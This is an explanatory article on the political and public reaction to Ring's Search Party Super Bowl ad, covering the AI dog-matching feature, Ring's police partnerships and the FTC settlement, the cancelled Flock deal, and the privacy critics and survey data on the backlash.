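# Political and public reaction to Ring's Search Party Super Bowl ad

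## The ad, the Search Party feature and Ring's record

Ring makes video doorbells and home security cameras, and Amazon has owned it since 2018. On February 8, 2026, during Super Bowl LX, Ring ran a 30-second ad for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for lost dogs in footage from cameras across a neighborhood. Many viewers saw the ad as promoting mass surveillance. Privacy experts, commentators on the left and right, and members of Congress attacked it, and Ring's founder gave a series of interviews to explain how the feature works.

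Some of the trouble came from the ad's format, which left out most of what happens in a search. Ring's history also contributed. By 2026, the company had dealt with police departments for years and had reached a federal settlement over how its staff had handled customers' videos.

### The ad

Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, narrates "Be A Hero In Your Neighborhood," the company's first Super Bowl ad, and appears in it with his dog Biscuit. According to People's *Ring Uses Its 2026 Super Bowl Ad to Help the U.S.*, the ad opens on a young girl receiving a puppy named Milo. "Pets are family," Siminoff says. "But every year, 10 million go missing." The girl hangs up a "Lost Dog" sign, and a montage of other families' posters follows. The trade site Ads of Brands, in *Miniac Partners With Ring on Super Bowl Ad* (2026), adds that the soundtrack is Harry Nilsson's "Without You" and that the montage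 ends on Siminoff holding up his phone with Search Party open. He says the way people look for lost pets "hasn't changed in years — until now."

The shot that drew the most comment comes halfway through the ad, at 15 seconds according to the technology journalist David Pogue's *The Ring Super Bowl Ad* (2026). It shows an animated neighborhood from above, with blue circles spreading outward from the houses as the cameras come on. Pogue compared the circles to beams from Skynet, the hostile machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films. In the voiceover, Siminoff explains that one post of a dog's photo "starts outdoor cameras looking for a match."

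In the ad, a neighbor's camera spots the dog Milo, a box labeled "Milo Match" appears around him on screen, and he goes home. 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet* quotes the closing lines, in which Siminoff reports more than one reunion a day since launch, urges viewers to "be a hero in your neighborhood" and ends with "Available to everyone for free right now." BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott* pointed out that he does not indicate whether camera owners can opt out.

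Pogue puts the ad's cost at $8 million, but that may be the going rate rather than what Ring paid. TVLine's *How Much Does A Super Bowl Commercial Cost In 2026?* (2026) gives $8 million as the average price of 30 seconds at this Super Bowl and reports that NBCUniversal sold a "handful" of slots for more than $10 million. The game averaged 125.6 million viewers in Nielsen's final count, according to the Associated Press' *Nielsen revises Super Bowl LX final rating to 125.6 million viewers* (2026). Ring put the ad online six days before it ran in the third quarter.

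The figure of 10 million has a source outside Ring. AARP's *Have Fido or Sparkles Gone Missing?* attributes an estimate of nearly 10 million missing pets a year to Petco Love Lost, a photo-matching service for lost animals, though its parent charity works with Ring. Ring's own blog post, *How Search Party for Dogs Is Reuniting Pets with Their Owners* (2026), changed this to "more than 10 million dogs." The United States has roughly 90 million dogs, by Amazon's estimate, so the blog's figure would mean that about one in nine goes missing every year. Most likely, someone wrote "dogs" instead of "pets" by mistake.

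Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a count of 99 dogs in 90 days in a post on X, which fits Siminoff's figure of a dog a day. That count is very small beside 10 million, though the feature was only three months old.

### How a search works

The owner of a missing dog posts a photo and description in Neighbors, Ring's app and feed for local safety posts, and starts a Search Party from that post. The feature is free, and in early February 2026 Amazon opened it to anyone in the United States, with or without a Ring camera. Ring limits searches to the area around the owner's home and shows the post to everyone in the area. The company presents both rules as protection against misuse.

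Ring's software then searches recordings from nearby outdoor cameras. It compares the dogs it finds with the missing one by breed, size, fur pattern and markings, and Pogue adds that it uses the time and place the dog got out. The Debrief's *Ring's Super Bowl Ad Revealed How Comfortable—and Uncomfortable—We've Become* quotes Jassy's statement in the post that Ring trained the AI on tens of thousands of dog videos.

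Search Party checks footage on Ring's servers, although Amazon's descriptions and the ad present the cameras as doing the searching. The Verge's *Ring's new Search Party feature is on by default*, from early October 2025, compares the feature to the smart alerts Ring already offered, in which the company's cloud software checks a customer's footage for people, vehicles or packages. Customers request those alerts themselves, whereas a neighbor's post triggers Search Party's check of other people's recordings.

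If the software finds a likely match, it sends the camera's owner an alert showing the missing dog's photo next to the clip. The dog's owner sees nothing at this stage. The camera's owner can ignore the alert, contact the dog's owner, or share the clip, which Ring then posts as a comment under the lost-dog post. Other people reading the post can presumably see the clip too. The search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner confirms that the dog is still missing.

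One of Ring's favorite success stories is that of Kurt Leichtentritt, an Air Force veteran in Surprise, Arizona, whose service dog in training, Lainey, escaped by jumping onto a trash can and over the backyard fence. He posted pictures of her, a description and her last known location. According to AARP, a couple of neighbors got alerts and contacted him, but Lainey had moved on by the time he arrived. Several hours later another person found her and held on to her until he came. It is hard to tell from Ring's count of reunions how many depended on a camera match rather than on a neighbor who had read the post.

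All Ring doorbells and outdoor cameras can take part in Search Party, according to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*. Two models that work both indoors and outdoors, the Stick Up Cam and the Outdoor Cam, qualify only if the owner has set them to "Outdoor," and indoor cameras never qualify. A camera also needs saved video, which requires a paid subscription. Every eligible camera takes part by default, but its owner can switch the feature off in the app's Control Center, for all cameras or one at a time. Critics had objected to that default months before the Super Bowl. The same menu has a separate switch for Fire Watch, which checks footage for flames and smoke when a wildfire is nearby.

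Accounts of the launch variously date it to September, October or November 2025. Amazon announced Search Party on September 30 and said that it would "start rolling out in November." In the days after the announcement, The Verge's writer and Ring users on Reddit found the setting already on for their cameras, which probably explains why 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs* dates the launch to October. But Siminoff's email to customers that same week also gave November for the rollout, and counting back Jassy's 90 days from the Super Bowl gives a date of about November 10. November 2025 is therefore the best date for the start of actual searches, although the setting was active on people's cameras about a month earlier.

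### The features and partners the ad left out

People reacting to the ad repeatedly brought up several other Ring products. The ad mentioned none of them, though a search starts with a post in Neighbors.

People without a Ring device can use Neighbors, and so can police agencies. Lost pets are among its most common subjects, and Amazon counted more than a million lost-or-found posts in a year. According to 404 Media, users have also posted for years about people they considered suspicious.

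Amazon announced Familiar Faces, Ring's facial recognition feature, on the same day as Search Party and scheduled it for December 2025. A camera owner saves the faces of friends and family, and the camera's alerts then include the name of whoever is at the door. The feature is off until the owner turns it on. In written answers to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Ring said that the face matching runs in the cloud (EFF, 2025). It also said that it deletes the profile of a visitor the owner has not named if that person does not appear again within the owner's video storage period, which runs from 30 to 180 days. A stranger's face scan can therefore stay on Ring's servers for up to half a year, and longer if the stranger keeps coming back.

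Community Requests lets local police ask camera owners near an incident for video. The request gives the time and place of the crime and a detective's contact details. Owners can choose which clips from that period to send, or ignore the request. Pogue, who calls it "a glorified tip line," reports that about 2,000 police departments take part and that it uses no AI or face recognition. Ring says that footage from Search Party does not feed into Community Requests.

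Axon, best known for the Taser, helps Ring run Community Requests. Siminoff told Pogue that Axon already works with police departments and can confirm that a request comes from one, so Ring no longer has to sign up each department itself. He said no money changes hands.

Flock Safety sells license plate cameras and drones to police. According to Pogue, about 6,000 departments own its plate readers. In October 2025, Ring and Flock announced plans to connect Flock's systems to Community Requests, with Flock verifying and logging police requests. They dropped the plan four days after the Super Bowl. Ring said in a statement, reproduced in FlowingData's *Ring cancels partnership with law enforcement supplier Flock* (2026), that the integration never launched and that no customer's video ever went to Flock.

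### Police partnerships, staff access and Siminoff's return

Police helped Ring grow in the late 2010s. According to 404 Media, departments promoted its doorbells to residents and in return got a system for requesting footage from individual users without a warrant. Users could refuse, but few rules governed what happened to the video once they agreed.

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, began pressing Amazon about police access to Ring footage in 2019. In an October 2025 letter to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, Markey (2025) wrote that the company had told him it set no security requirements for police agencies that received footage and no limits on how long they kept it or whom they shared it with. It also did not require police to have any particular evidence before requesting footage. This account comes from a persistent critic, but Markey also credits Amazon with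 reforms after his inquiry. The company made clear to users that sharing was their choice, and it stopped forwarding their posts about incidents to police on its own initiative. When Markey wrote again in 2022, Amazon declined to make end-to-end encryption the default. With that encryption, only the owner's enrolled devices can unlock the video, so Ring could not view it or hand it over.

In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged Ring with giving employees and contractors nearly unrestricted access to customers' private videos. The FTC said one employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in places like their bedrooms and bathrooms over several months, and stopped only after a colleague noticed. The agency also charged that weak security had let hackers take over accounts and cameras, and that Ring had used customers' videos to train algorithms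 without consent. The last charge is directly relevant to Search Party, which uses AI to analyze customers' recordings.

Ring settled with the FTC for $5.8 million without admitting to all of the allegations. The order also required the company to delete data and algorithms derived from videos it "unlawfully reviewed," according to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for "Egregious Violations of Users' Privacy"* (2023). The FTC later sent refunds to more than 117,000 customers.

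Siminoff left Ring in 2023. While he was away, the company scaled back its police partnerships and cultivated a softer image, in part through *Ring Nation*, a short-lived television show of funny and touching doorbell clips. He returned in 2025 and reversed course. GeekWire reports that he has been open about restoring ties with law enforcement, which he sees as part of Ring's original mission of making neighborhoods safer, and that he acknowledged not everyone inside the company agreed. The Flock plan and Search Party both date from this period.

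### Immigration enforcement

Pogue thinks the same ad would have caused little alarm a couple of years earlier, and that people reacted differently because of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). By February 2026, he writes, millions of people had watched federal forces enter homes without warrants, use facial recognition to track their targets and shoot US citizens. In his October letter, Markey had already cited a report that ICE was giving its officers facial recognition tools and warned that immigration officials might seek Ring's data.

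Ring says that it has no partnership with ICE and shares no video with it. The worry in early 2026 was mostly that camera owners would give clips to local police who asked for them, and the police would pass them on to ICE. This was easy to imagine because of Flock, which Ring still planned to link up with on the night of the Super Bowl. Flock had paused pilot programs with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, in 2025. But according to Fortune (2026), Flock holds that its data belongs to the police departments that buy its cameras, and that it cannot overrule a department that chooses to work with ICE. GeekWire mentions reports that some departments on Flock's network had run searches on ICE's behalf.

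## How viewers reacted after the Super Bowl

People began attacking the ad online on the night of the game, and talk about Ring peaked two days later. Among mentions of the company that took a side, negative ones outnumbered positive ones by more than three to one. But market researchers who showed the ad to panels of ordinary viewers found it was one of the best-liked of the night. These results are compatible because people who post about a company are a small, self-selected group, and much of their anger was about things the ad had left out.

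### From game night to late February

Siminoff did not expect the reaction. He told Pogue that Ring had emailed tens of millions of customers about Search Party and heard no complaints. That is not quite right, because people had already objected to the default setting. The ad showed the feature to a far larger audience.

Sharareh Drury, an Iranian American journalist in Irvine, California, had a Ring camera on her front door when she saw the ad. According to *Surveillance At Your Front Door* (Ashour, 2026), she told her father, "This is about catching and snatching," and wondered whether to get rid of the camera. On X, the comedian Bridget Phetasy called Search Party "terrifying" and said the worst part was that "we opted into this."

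PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that by Monday, February 9, thousands of posts on X had called the idea creepy. Users in a busy Reddit thread discussed whether the ad showed a "Dystopian future?" The top commenters found it cute on the surface but worried that Ring could easily turn the same system on people. Many said they were getting rid of their Ring devices and often suggested other brands, such as Reolink, UniFi and Wyze. Jassy's post about the 99 dogs attracted similar replies. PetaPixel's *People Are Freaked Out by the Ring Doorbell Camera Super Bowl Ad* (2026) reproduced a joke from that day in which the government asks how to get Americans to accept constant surveillance and Ring suggests puppies.

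Online discussion of Ring moved away from the Super Bowl within days, according to *How Ring's Super Bowl LX Ad Sparked a Privacy Firestorm* by PeakMetrics, a company that monitors online conversation for brands. The Super Bowl accounted for 60.1% of all mentions of Ring on February 7 and 8, but only 21.0% on February 9, when Flock Safety accounted for 22.9%. By February 10, which PeakMetrics calls the biggest day of the period, the Super Bowl's share had fallen to 9.0%, and reporters were linking Ring's cameras to police access and immigration enforcement. PeakMetrics says the turning point came when EFF called Search Party a "surveillance nightmare", but EFF published its post on February 10, a day after mentions of Flock had overtaken those of the Super Bowl, and the phrase appeared in just 2.1% of mentions.

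Also on February 10, the FBI released doorbell footage of a masked, armed person at the home of Nancy Guthrie, the missing mother of the television host Savannah Guthrie. The camera was a Google Nest, and Fortune (2026) reports that Google had recovered the video from its back-end systems. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said agents had managed to "excavate" material that people would expect to have been deleted. Some of the peak in talk about Ring may be due to the Guthrie case rather than the ad, but PeakMetrics does not separate the two.

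Matt Nelson, who runs the pet-humor accounts WeRateDogs and has nearly 20 million followers, according to The Ringer, posted his video in the same few days. He said Ring was using people's love of dogs to "manufacture consent for mass surveillance." The A.V. Club's *WeRateDogs breaks down Ring's consent-manufacturing Super Bowl commercial* also reports his argument that Ring's real business is a surveillance network that makes "well-meaning neighbors into informants for ICE." He acknowledged Ring's statement that it has no partnership with ICE, but said Flock supplied police with data "including Ring footage," which then reached ICE. Ring says its link with Flock never went live, so Nelson appears to have been wrong about the footage. His claim that ICE had benefited from Flock's own data rested on reporting by 404 Media.

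Nelson also argued that Search Party is bad at finding dogs, since finding one a day amounts to 0.03% of the lost-dog reports Ring receives in a year. The figure is roughly consistent with Amazon's yearly count of pet posts, although that count also includes found animals. He advised worried owners to get their dogs microchipped.

Ring canceled its planned partnership with Flock on February 12, a day after Senator Markey had sent Amazon another letter. People with very different politics celebrated. *Internet Bullies Ring Doorbell Into Canceling Surveillance State*, from the conservative sports and culture site OutKick, said "bullying has once again worked." The Daily Dot's *Backlash works! Ring cancels Flock partnership after Super Bowl surveillance uproar* described critics cheering a rare retreat by a surveillance company. The news prolonged the argument, and on February 13 Flock accounted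 for 40.2% of all mentions of Ring.

By then people were posting videos of themselves taking down or smashing their cameras. The best known, with more than 3.2 million views, came from Maggie Butler, a Seattle artist who pulled the camera off her porch and gave it the middle finger. She had bought it to deter package thieves. Another widely shared post told people to throw out their Ring cameras, but it also urged them to drop Spotify and stay away from Starbucks, so it was part of a wider boycott campaign. Some Ring owners instead followed a Reddit guide to switching off Search Party and other sharing features.

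Wyze, a cheaper camera brand founded by former Amazon employees, mocked the ad in a parody called "Definitely Only for Dogs." PetaPixel's *Wyze Mocks Ring as Super Bowl Ad Fallout Continues* (2026) quotes its boast that "We could find literally anyone," followed by an assurance that the company would only look for dogs. Wyze also mocked Siminoff's line that the way people look for lost pets hadn't changed in years, bringing up microchips, Apple's tracking tags and social media. Wyze had an obvious interest in criticizing Ring, since it was one of the brands people on Reddit were recommending instead.

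The ad stayed up on YouTube, where The Ringer reported "a mountain of outraged comments." One read: "They don't even try to hide their dystopian plans. They advertise them." On February 19, the Creative Good newsletter *It's time to get rid of networked cameras* (2026) was still quoting new readers' favorite comments from the YouTube page. That day Holman (2026) wrote in The New York Times that Siminoff was on an "apology tour" of television news shows, "or maybe an explanation tour." PeakMetrics' daily figures stop on February 13, so it is hard to say how quickly the anger faded after that.

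### What conservatives and liberals feared

Conservative outlets covered the story immediately. The Daily Wire ran a news report, Harding's *Ring’s ‘Lost Dog’ Super Bowl Commercial Sparks Mass Surveillance Fears*, rather than an opinion piece. It collected hostile posts but also mentioned people who found the ad harmless or pointed out that camera owners could opt out.

OutKick's *Ring 'Lost Puppy' Super Bowl Commercial Goes Viral* expressed concern mainly about the government. It doubted that Ring was part of any conspiracy to spy on Americans, but it said officials could "easily tap into our devices" and attributed the public's suspicion to the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened federal surveillance powers. Liberty Nation, another conservative site, examined Ring's privacy policy, which promises to withhold customers' information from the government unless the law requires Ring to comply.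 Liberty Nation called that condition "quite the exception." Its examples of untrustworthy authorities were those who installed speed cameras and "spied on moms at school board meetings," a grievance of the American right.

C. Douglas Golden was angrier at the companies. In The Western Journal's *Ring Doorbell Camera Ad Asks Users to Opt In to Mass Surveillance*, he called the ad "privatized Big Brother through emotional blackmail." People used to say that if a digital service was free, you were the product. With AI, Golden wrote, customers can pay a high price and still be the product. (His headline gets one thing backwards, since Ring had opted its customers in already.)

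On the liberal side, the commentator Paul Waldman described a camera owner who worries that ICE will use her footage "to kidnap some of your neighbors." In *Congrats on Joining the Ubiquitous Surveillance Panopticon*, he described how license plate data can pass from Flock to local police and then to ICE. He also blamed the billionaires who run technology companies, and quoted Oracle's Larry Ellison telling investors that citizens will be "on their best behavior" under constant recording. The Ringer's Brian Phillips wrote that the moment was sinister because surveillance technology and AI were converging with "authoritarian politics."

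None of the four conservative articles on the ad mentioned ICE, which was central for Waldman and Nelson. The conservative writers mostly imagined the state watching people like their own readers, while the liberals imagined the Trump administration using neighbors' cameras to find immigrants and, in Phillips's case, protesters. The two sides came closest to agreeing on corporate power, where Golden and Waldman made almost the same complaint about companies that profit from their customers' data. When Ring dropped Flock, it addressed the fear about ICE but not Golden's objection or the legal demands that bothered Liberty Nation.

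### Measuring the posts

PeakMetrics collected 82,688 mentions of Ring on X and also tracked news coverage. It then sorted the mentions by subject and by tone:

| Subject | Negative | Positive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mentions of Ring | 48.9% | 14.1% | 37.0% |
| The Super Bowl ad | 24.4% | 35.2% | 40.4% |
| Flock Safety | 61.4% | 4.4% | 34.2% |

Mentions of the ad itself leaned positive. PeakMetrics concludes that the ad worked and that discussion of Flock accounts "almost entirely" for the hostile balance overall, but its own numbers don't support the second claim. Even if Flock had made up 40.2% of mentions throughout, as it did on February 13, it would have contributed only about 25 of the 48.9 percentage points of negative mentions. The other half would have come from complaints about other topics.

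The first claim is also weaker than it looks. Much of the talk about the ad dates from before and during the game, when the coverage included previews of that night's commercials. PeakMetrics also does not explain how it sorted posts that attacked the ad by bringing up Flock, so some of them may have been counted in the Flock group. Its account of the peak is inconsistent too. It gives 34,770 mentions for game day "and again two days later" but elsewhere says that February 10 was bigger than game day.

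Bots probably didn't create the backlash. PeakMetrics put Ring's bot rate at 6.2%, against 9% to 16% for most of the brand categories it monitored around the game. But posts from likely bots averaged 296.6 retweets, compared with 117.2 for posts from likely humans. Bots may have helped those posts spread, or they may have joined threads that were already popular.

PeakMetrics found language about boycotts or cancellations in 17.1% of relevant mentions. The same share of the posts on X would be about 14,000. Ashour cites a 2023 estimate that 10 million American households have Ring cameras, so even if each of those posts came from a different Ring household, they would represent about one in 700 of those households. People can also get rid of a camera without posting about it on X.

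### Viewers who liked the ad

Harding quotes one viewer who thought the Ring commercial was "by far the best part of this entire Super Bowl." More viewers liked the ad than the posts on X would suggest.

The polling company HarrisX (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 9,707 adults and showed each person up to five randomly chosen Super Bowl ads. More than 500 people rated each ad on eight measures, including its believability and its effect on the advertiser's reputation. Ring's ad scored 91.8 out of 100 and ranked second of 70, behind a Lay's commercial about a family potato farm.

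iSpot, which measures advertising, surveyed viewers about how much they enjoyed each ad. Ring's finished first, with a likeability score of 755 on a scale that runs to 950, according to EMARKETER's *The top three Super Bowl ads tapped into emotion and brand recognition*. The Super Bowl norm is 641.

A third company, System1, records the emotions people feel as they watch, including fear, anger and contempt, and converts them into a star rating that is meant to predict long-term growth. In System1's *America’s Favorite Super Bowl LX Ads*, Ring came sixth with 4.5 stars. The average Super Bowl ad got 2.7, and ads with AI messaging averaged 2.1. But System1 had already published Ring's rating on February 4, four days before the game, so its panel responded before the backlash began.

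These tests are better evidence of what the public thought of the ad than posts on X, because the researchers chose whom to ask. They show that OutKick was wrong to call the response "almost universally negative." They are weaker evidence of what people thought of Search Party itself, because none of the published measures covers privacy, and a person who enjoyed seeing Milo come home might still have been annoyed to learn that Ring had switched the feature on for her own camera. The media monitoring firm CARMA followed coverage from February 2 to 16 and, in *Visibility vs Effectiveness*, called the ad "significantly more polarising" than Amazon's other Super Bowl commercial, for Alexa+, which seems about right.

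YouGov (2026) asked people what they had heard about various brands and whether they would consider buying from them, then compared answers from the week after the game with those from the week before. Ring is not in the published top ten, but its absence is weak evidence of whether the week's events hurt its reputation. The ranking covered only brands that YouGov had tracked continuously (Marketing Dive, 2026), and Ring may not have been one of them.

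### Did customers leave?

There are no good public figures for how many people returned Ring cameras, canceled their subscriptions or decided against buying one. Journalists mostly relied on what people said online. Axios' *Doorbell cams, surveillance tech face growing backlash* (2026) reported that Reddit users "claimed" to be requesting refunds from Amazon. In June, BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?* found "no evidence of a mass exodus yet," although videos of people removing their cameras were still appearing.

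The nearest thing to sales data is Grips Intelligence's *Ring* (2026), a retail data vendor's estimate that covers Amazon and three other chains. It counts more than 700,000 Ring products sold from January through August and puts the summer decline in revenue at 6.6% in one place and 10% in another. It doesn't compare sales before and after the Super Bowl, and Prime Day is an ordinary explanation for a summer dip. In late June Amazon cut the price of its newest battery doorbell from $99 to $49 for the event, according to Gizmodo's *Ring Battery Doorbell at 50% Off and a Record Low* (2026), and people who had been planning to buy one probably did so then.

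A scandal might not show up in Ring's sales. Axios points out that Ring reported record sales in the same month of 2019 that news broke of hackers getting into its cameras. Video doorbells remain common. A Reviews.org survey of 1,000 adults, which PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026) covered in April, found that 39% of households own one. That figure includes every brand, so it still counts people who have switched off Search Party or replaced a Ring with a Wyze.

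Security Systems News, a trade publication for people who sell security equipment, polled its readers about the Ring and Flock controversy. Half said it had started new discussions with customers but caused no major fallout, and 90 percent thought such episodes were creating trust issues for the industry, according to the publication's article *Surveillance controversy shakes trust*. The publication doesn't report how many readers answered.

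Discussion of the subject continued into the summer. In July, the website of consumer technology broadcaster Kim Komando released an episode titled *Why people are ditching Ring cameras*. A Harris Poll published in June, and paid for by a company that sells security cameras, found that three-quarters of Americans want an on/off switch for AI surveillance, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Three-Quarters of Americans Want ‘On/Off’ Switch for AI Surveillance* (2026).

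The most useful later poll, YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), surveyed 1,003 adult citizens in mid-June about when technology companies should hand over customers' data to federal agencies that ask for it. It didn't mention Ring. For ICE, 44% said rarely or never, compared with 31% for the FBI. This fits the idea that immigration enforcement made people warier of sharing data than ordinary police work did. But neither this poll nor the Harris one has a matching survey from before the Super Bowl, so they can't show whether the ad changed anyone's mind.

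## The case against the ad: privacy experts and Glenn Greenwald

Most of the experts who attacked the ad objected to the system behind the search, not to finding lost dogs. In that system, one company holds video from a huge number of homes, can search it by computer and has long worked with the police. The journalist Glenn Greenwald went further and linked the ad to Google's recovery of doorbell video in the Nancy Guthrie case. Several critics got facts wrong, Greenwald most of all, though his best-known mistake made his case look weaker than it is.

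### Chris Gilliard and luxury surveillance

Chris Gilliard, a privacy scholar who co-directs the Critical Internet Studies Institute, told 404 Media that the ad was a clumsy attempt "to put a cuddly face on a rather dystopian reality." He described that reality as "widespread networked surveillance" by a company that has cozy relationships with police and other surveillance firms.

Mark Hurst, who writes the Creative Good newsletter and interviewed Gilliard about a week after the game, distinguishes networked cameras from closed-circuit ones. A closed-circuit camera keeps its footage on the premises, and Hurst sees nothing wrong with that. A networked camera sends its footage to a company first, and other parties may then get access. Hurst thinks the ad's blue circles revealed this difference by showing separate porches as parts of one system under Amazon's control. He also says that companies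 like Ring keep a dossier of inferences about each person they record and give advertisers access to what they learn, but he offers no evidence for either claim.

Gilliard makes the same distinction. In an interview at the University of Virginia's law school, he said that people who feel they need a camera should get one. But he sees a huge difference between a server in a basement cabinet and a setup that involves Amazon and a police fusion center, where agencies pool intelligence. His objection would therefore apply even if Search Party only ever looked for dogs.

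He is best known for the idea of "luxury surveillance," which he and David Golumbia, an English professor, set out in Real Life's *Luxury Surveillance*. They define it as surveillance that people pay for and regard as a benefit. Its opposite is imposed surveillance, which people would refuse if they could. Their main example compares the Apple Watch with the ankle monitor that people on parole have to wear. Both devices collect and upload intimate data, and the watch can collect more. But people who wear the watch rarely think of it as surveillance, because they expect the data to work in their favor.

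A Ring camera fits the definition, but while a watch mostly records the person who bought it, a doorbell also records neighbors, couriers and anyone else who walks past, and the benefit goes to the buyer. Gilliard says some people think they will always be on "the right end of the camera." He expects the harm to fall first and hardest on marginalized people, but in *Through to Thriving* (Navaroli, 2025), an interview from three months before the ad, he also warned everyone else, "It's also coming for you." This may help explain why the overhead shot, in which an owner's house is just one more circle on the map, bothered so many Ring owners.

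Search Party also makes the luxury more appealing, since it is free and offers something almost everyone wants. Gilliard argues that people who embrace such devices help normalize surveillance for everyone. 404 Media makes a related point by contrasting Palantir, which sells data analysis to governments, with Ring, whose network homeowners paid for and mostly installed themselves. Gilliard holds buyers responsible for that. In a 2022 article for The Atlantic, which IAPP's *Op-ed* (2022) summarizes, he wrote that to buy into these products "is to tacitly support their associated harms."

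Gilliard's weakest claim is that the cameras don't make anyone safer. He told his UVA interviewer that there was no empirical evidence that they do, and the Real Life essay asserts that owners are no safer and feel less safe. Neither gives any figures. He does have two good anecdotes. A friend in Beverly Hills got a Ring doorbell and was soon sending him clips of strangers who had lingered outside, asking whether to call the police. When somebody egged Gilliard's own car, a neighbor offered to send the police his Ring footage. Gilliard declined and cleaned the car, because he didn't want to set the police on what was probably a kid. The stories show how a camera can turn a nuisance into a police matter, but not whether it deters burglars.

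Gilliard likes to cite an open letter in which, as he remembers it, an Amazon engineer called Ring's doorbell incompatible with a free society. He thinks some technologies are "best smashed into bits" and does not want Ring to be reformed. Most of the other critics asked for less drastic measures.

### What else could Ring search for?

Ring already offers face recognition through Familiar Faces, and with Search Party it can also search a whole neighborhood's footage. In a February 10 post, the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote that it "doesn't take much to imagine" Ring combining the two, which would let the company "identify, track, and locate anything — human, pet, and otherwise."

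This is a prediction, which EFF bases on Ring's record rather than on any known plan. According to the post, Ring was courting police departments with giveaways as early as 2016 and gave them access to people's footage without warrants. Ring claimed it had ended this practice in 2024, but soon afterward formed partnerships with Axon and Flock. The pattern is real and makes Ring's current promises harder to trust. But "warrantless access" is a broad term here, and it includes the old request system, in which owners could refuse to share footage.

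EFF also blurs the difference between matching dogs and identifying people when it calls Search Party "AI-driven biometric identification." Search Party matches dogs by appearance, and Ring says it isn't designed to process human biometrics, according to GeekWire. EFF's warning that scanning faces without explicit consent may violate some states' privacy laws applies only to Familiar Faces.

In a post dated three days later, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked, "That power may be applied to puppies today, but where else could it go?" Its examples of possible uses include immigration-related searches and searches for people in T-shirts with certain political messages. The ACLU of Utah carries the post on its site.

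The T-shirt example is in one respect closer to Search Party than face recognition is. Software would find a slogan on a shirt by appearance, as it does a brown dog with white paws. Neither search needs biometric data, so Ring's assurance about human biometrics wouldn't rule out a search by clothing. The ACLU adds that AI camera networks have already gathered vast amounts of data about the political messages on bumper stickers and yard signs.

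The ACLU also has an economic explanation for why Ring would want Search Party. The feature gets better as more cameras join, which economists call positive returns to scale. A new competitor with a better camera would still lack a neighborhood full of other customers' cameras to search, so the feature works as a "moat" around Ring's business. The ACLU thinks this probably explains why Ring makes customers pay extra to avoid its cloud, even though storing their video costs the company money. If that is right, Ring has a commercial reason to keep adding searches, whatever its founder's motives. EPIC's *The Guardian* (2026), a post by the Electronic Privacy Information Center that excerpts the newspaper's coverage, quotes a blunter criticism from Jeramie Scott, who runs the group's surveillance oversight program. He said Ring was "just trying to protect its bottom line" and worried that it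 would keep expanding unless federal law stopped it.

Daniel Solove, a law professor who writes about privacy, says in *Three TV Commercials Show What's Wrong with Big Tech, Privacy, and AI* (2026) that technology stories often start with "a happy use today" and that unhappy uses come later. He compares this to Hansel and Gretel finding the candy house, which delights them until they learn why someone is feeding them. He asks why cameras that can track down dogs couldn't also track down people.

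This argument is weak on its own. Almost every useful invention has eventually been put to some bad use, so we can't infer from that pattern whether Search Party in particular will be. The argument is much stronger when combined with what the other critics found. Familiar Faces shows that Ring has the means, and the moat the ACLU described gives it a motive. A leaked email quoted by AppleInsider also suggests ambition, with Siminoff looking forward to a future where Ring could "zero out crime in neighborhoods."

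Solove's other argument, which does not depend on predictions, is that the problem is collective. He was replying to Siminoff, who had answered the charge of mass surveillance by saying, "You get to choose what you want to do with your individual home." A person can refuse to buy a camera, or switch off Search Party on the one she has, and still be recorded every time she goes out if enough of her neighbors' cameras take part. Solove is correct, and no improvement to Ring's settings menu would answer his objection, because only camera owners can use the menu.

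### A former intelligence officer's view

Dennis Desmond worked in counterintelligence for the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency and now teaches at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia. In an article for The Conversation, republished by Route Fifty as *Amazon’s Ring wanted to track your pets* (2026), he describes how spying has changed. In his day, government agencies intercepted the signals, flew the satellites, ran the human sources and analyzed the results, all inside a closed system with legal oversight. Now companies sell "intelligence as a service," and governments subscribe to sensor data, facial recognition and behavioral analytics.

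Desmond writes that the "intelligence value" of doorbell cameras "is undeniable," though nobody designed them as intelligence tools. He calls what they do "intelligence collection by proxy," which runs constantly in the background and belongs to private owners. He worries about oversight, because commercial providers often operate under much looser legal restrictions than agencies do, so an agency can get around privacy law by going to a company. Investigators can often use footage from consumers' cameras without a warrant.

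This is a useful description of the market, but Ring doesn't fit it very well. Desmond mainly describes companies that sell data to governments, and neither Search Party nor the canceled Flock plan involved selling footage. He also treats Search Party as a proposal, though it had been running for three months.

The legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson had given a similar warning just before the game. In *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination*, Ferguson (2026) argues that police and prosecutors looking for evidence can also obtain the data smart devices collect to help their owners, and describes "a world of self-surveillance with few legal protections." The title refers to one protection, the warrant, but Desmond's concern is that investigators often don't need one.

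### The Nancy Guthrie footage

Nancy Guthrie, 84, vanished from her home near Tucson, Arizona, on February 1, a week before the Super Bowl. According to KPBS (2026), Pima County Sheriff Chris Nanos said at first that her Google Nest doorbell camera had disconnected that night and that its software had detected motion about half an hour later. He said there was no video because Guthrie had no paid subscription and the system had overwritten the data. The camera was missing from the door.

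When the FBI released the video after all, it attributed the footage to "residual data" in a statement that TechRadar reproduces. Gold and Stelter report in *How Google played a key role in recovering the video* that Google's engineers took several days to recover it, and that the job was so complex that investigators didn't know whether it would work.

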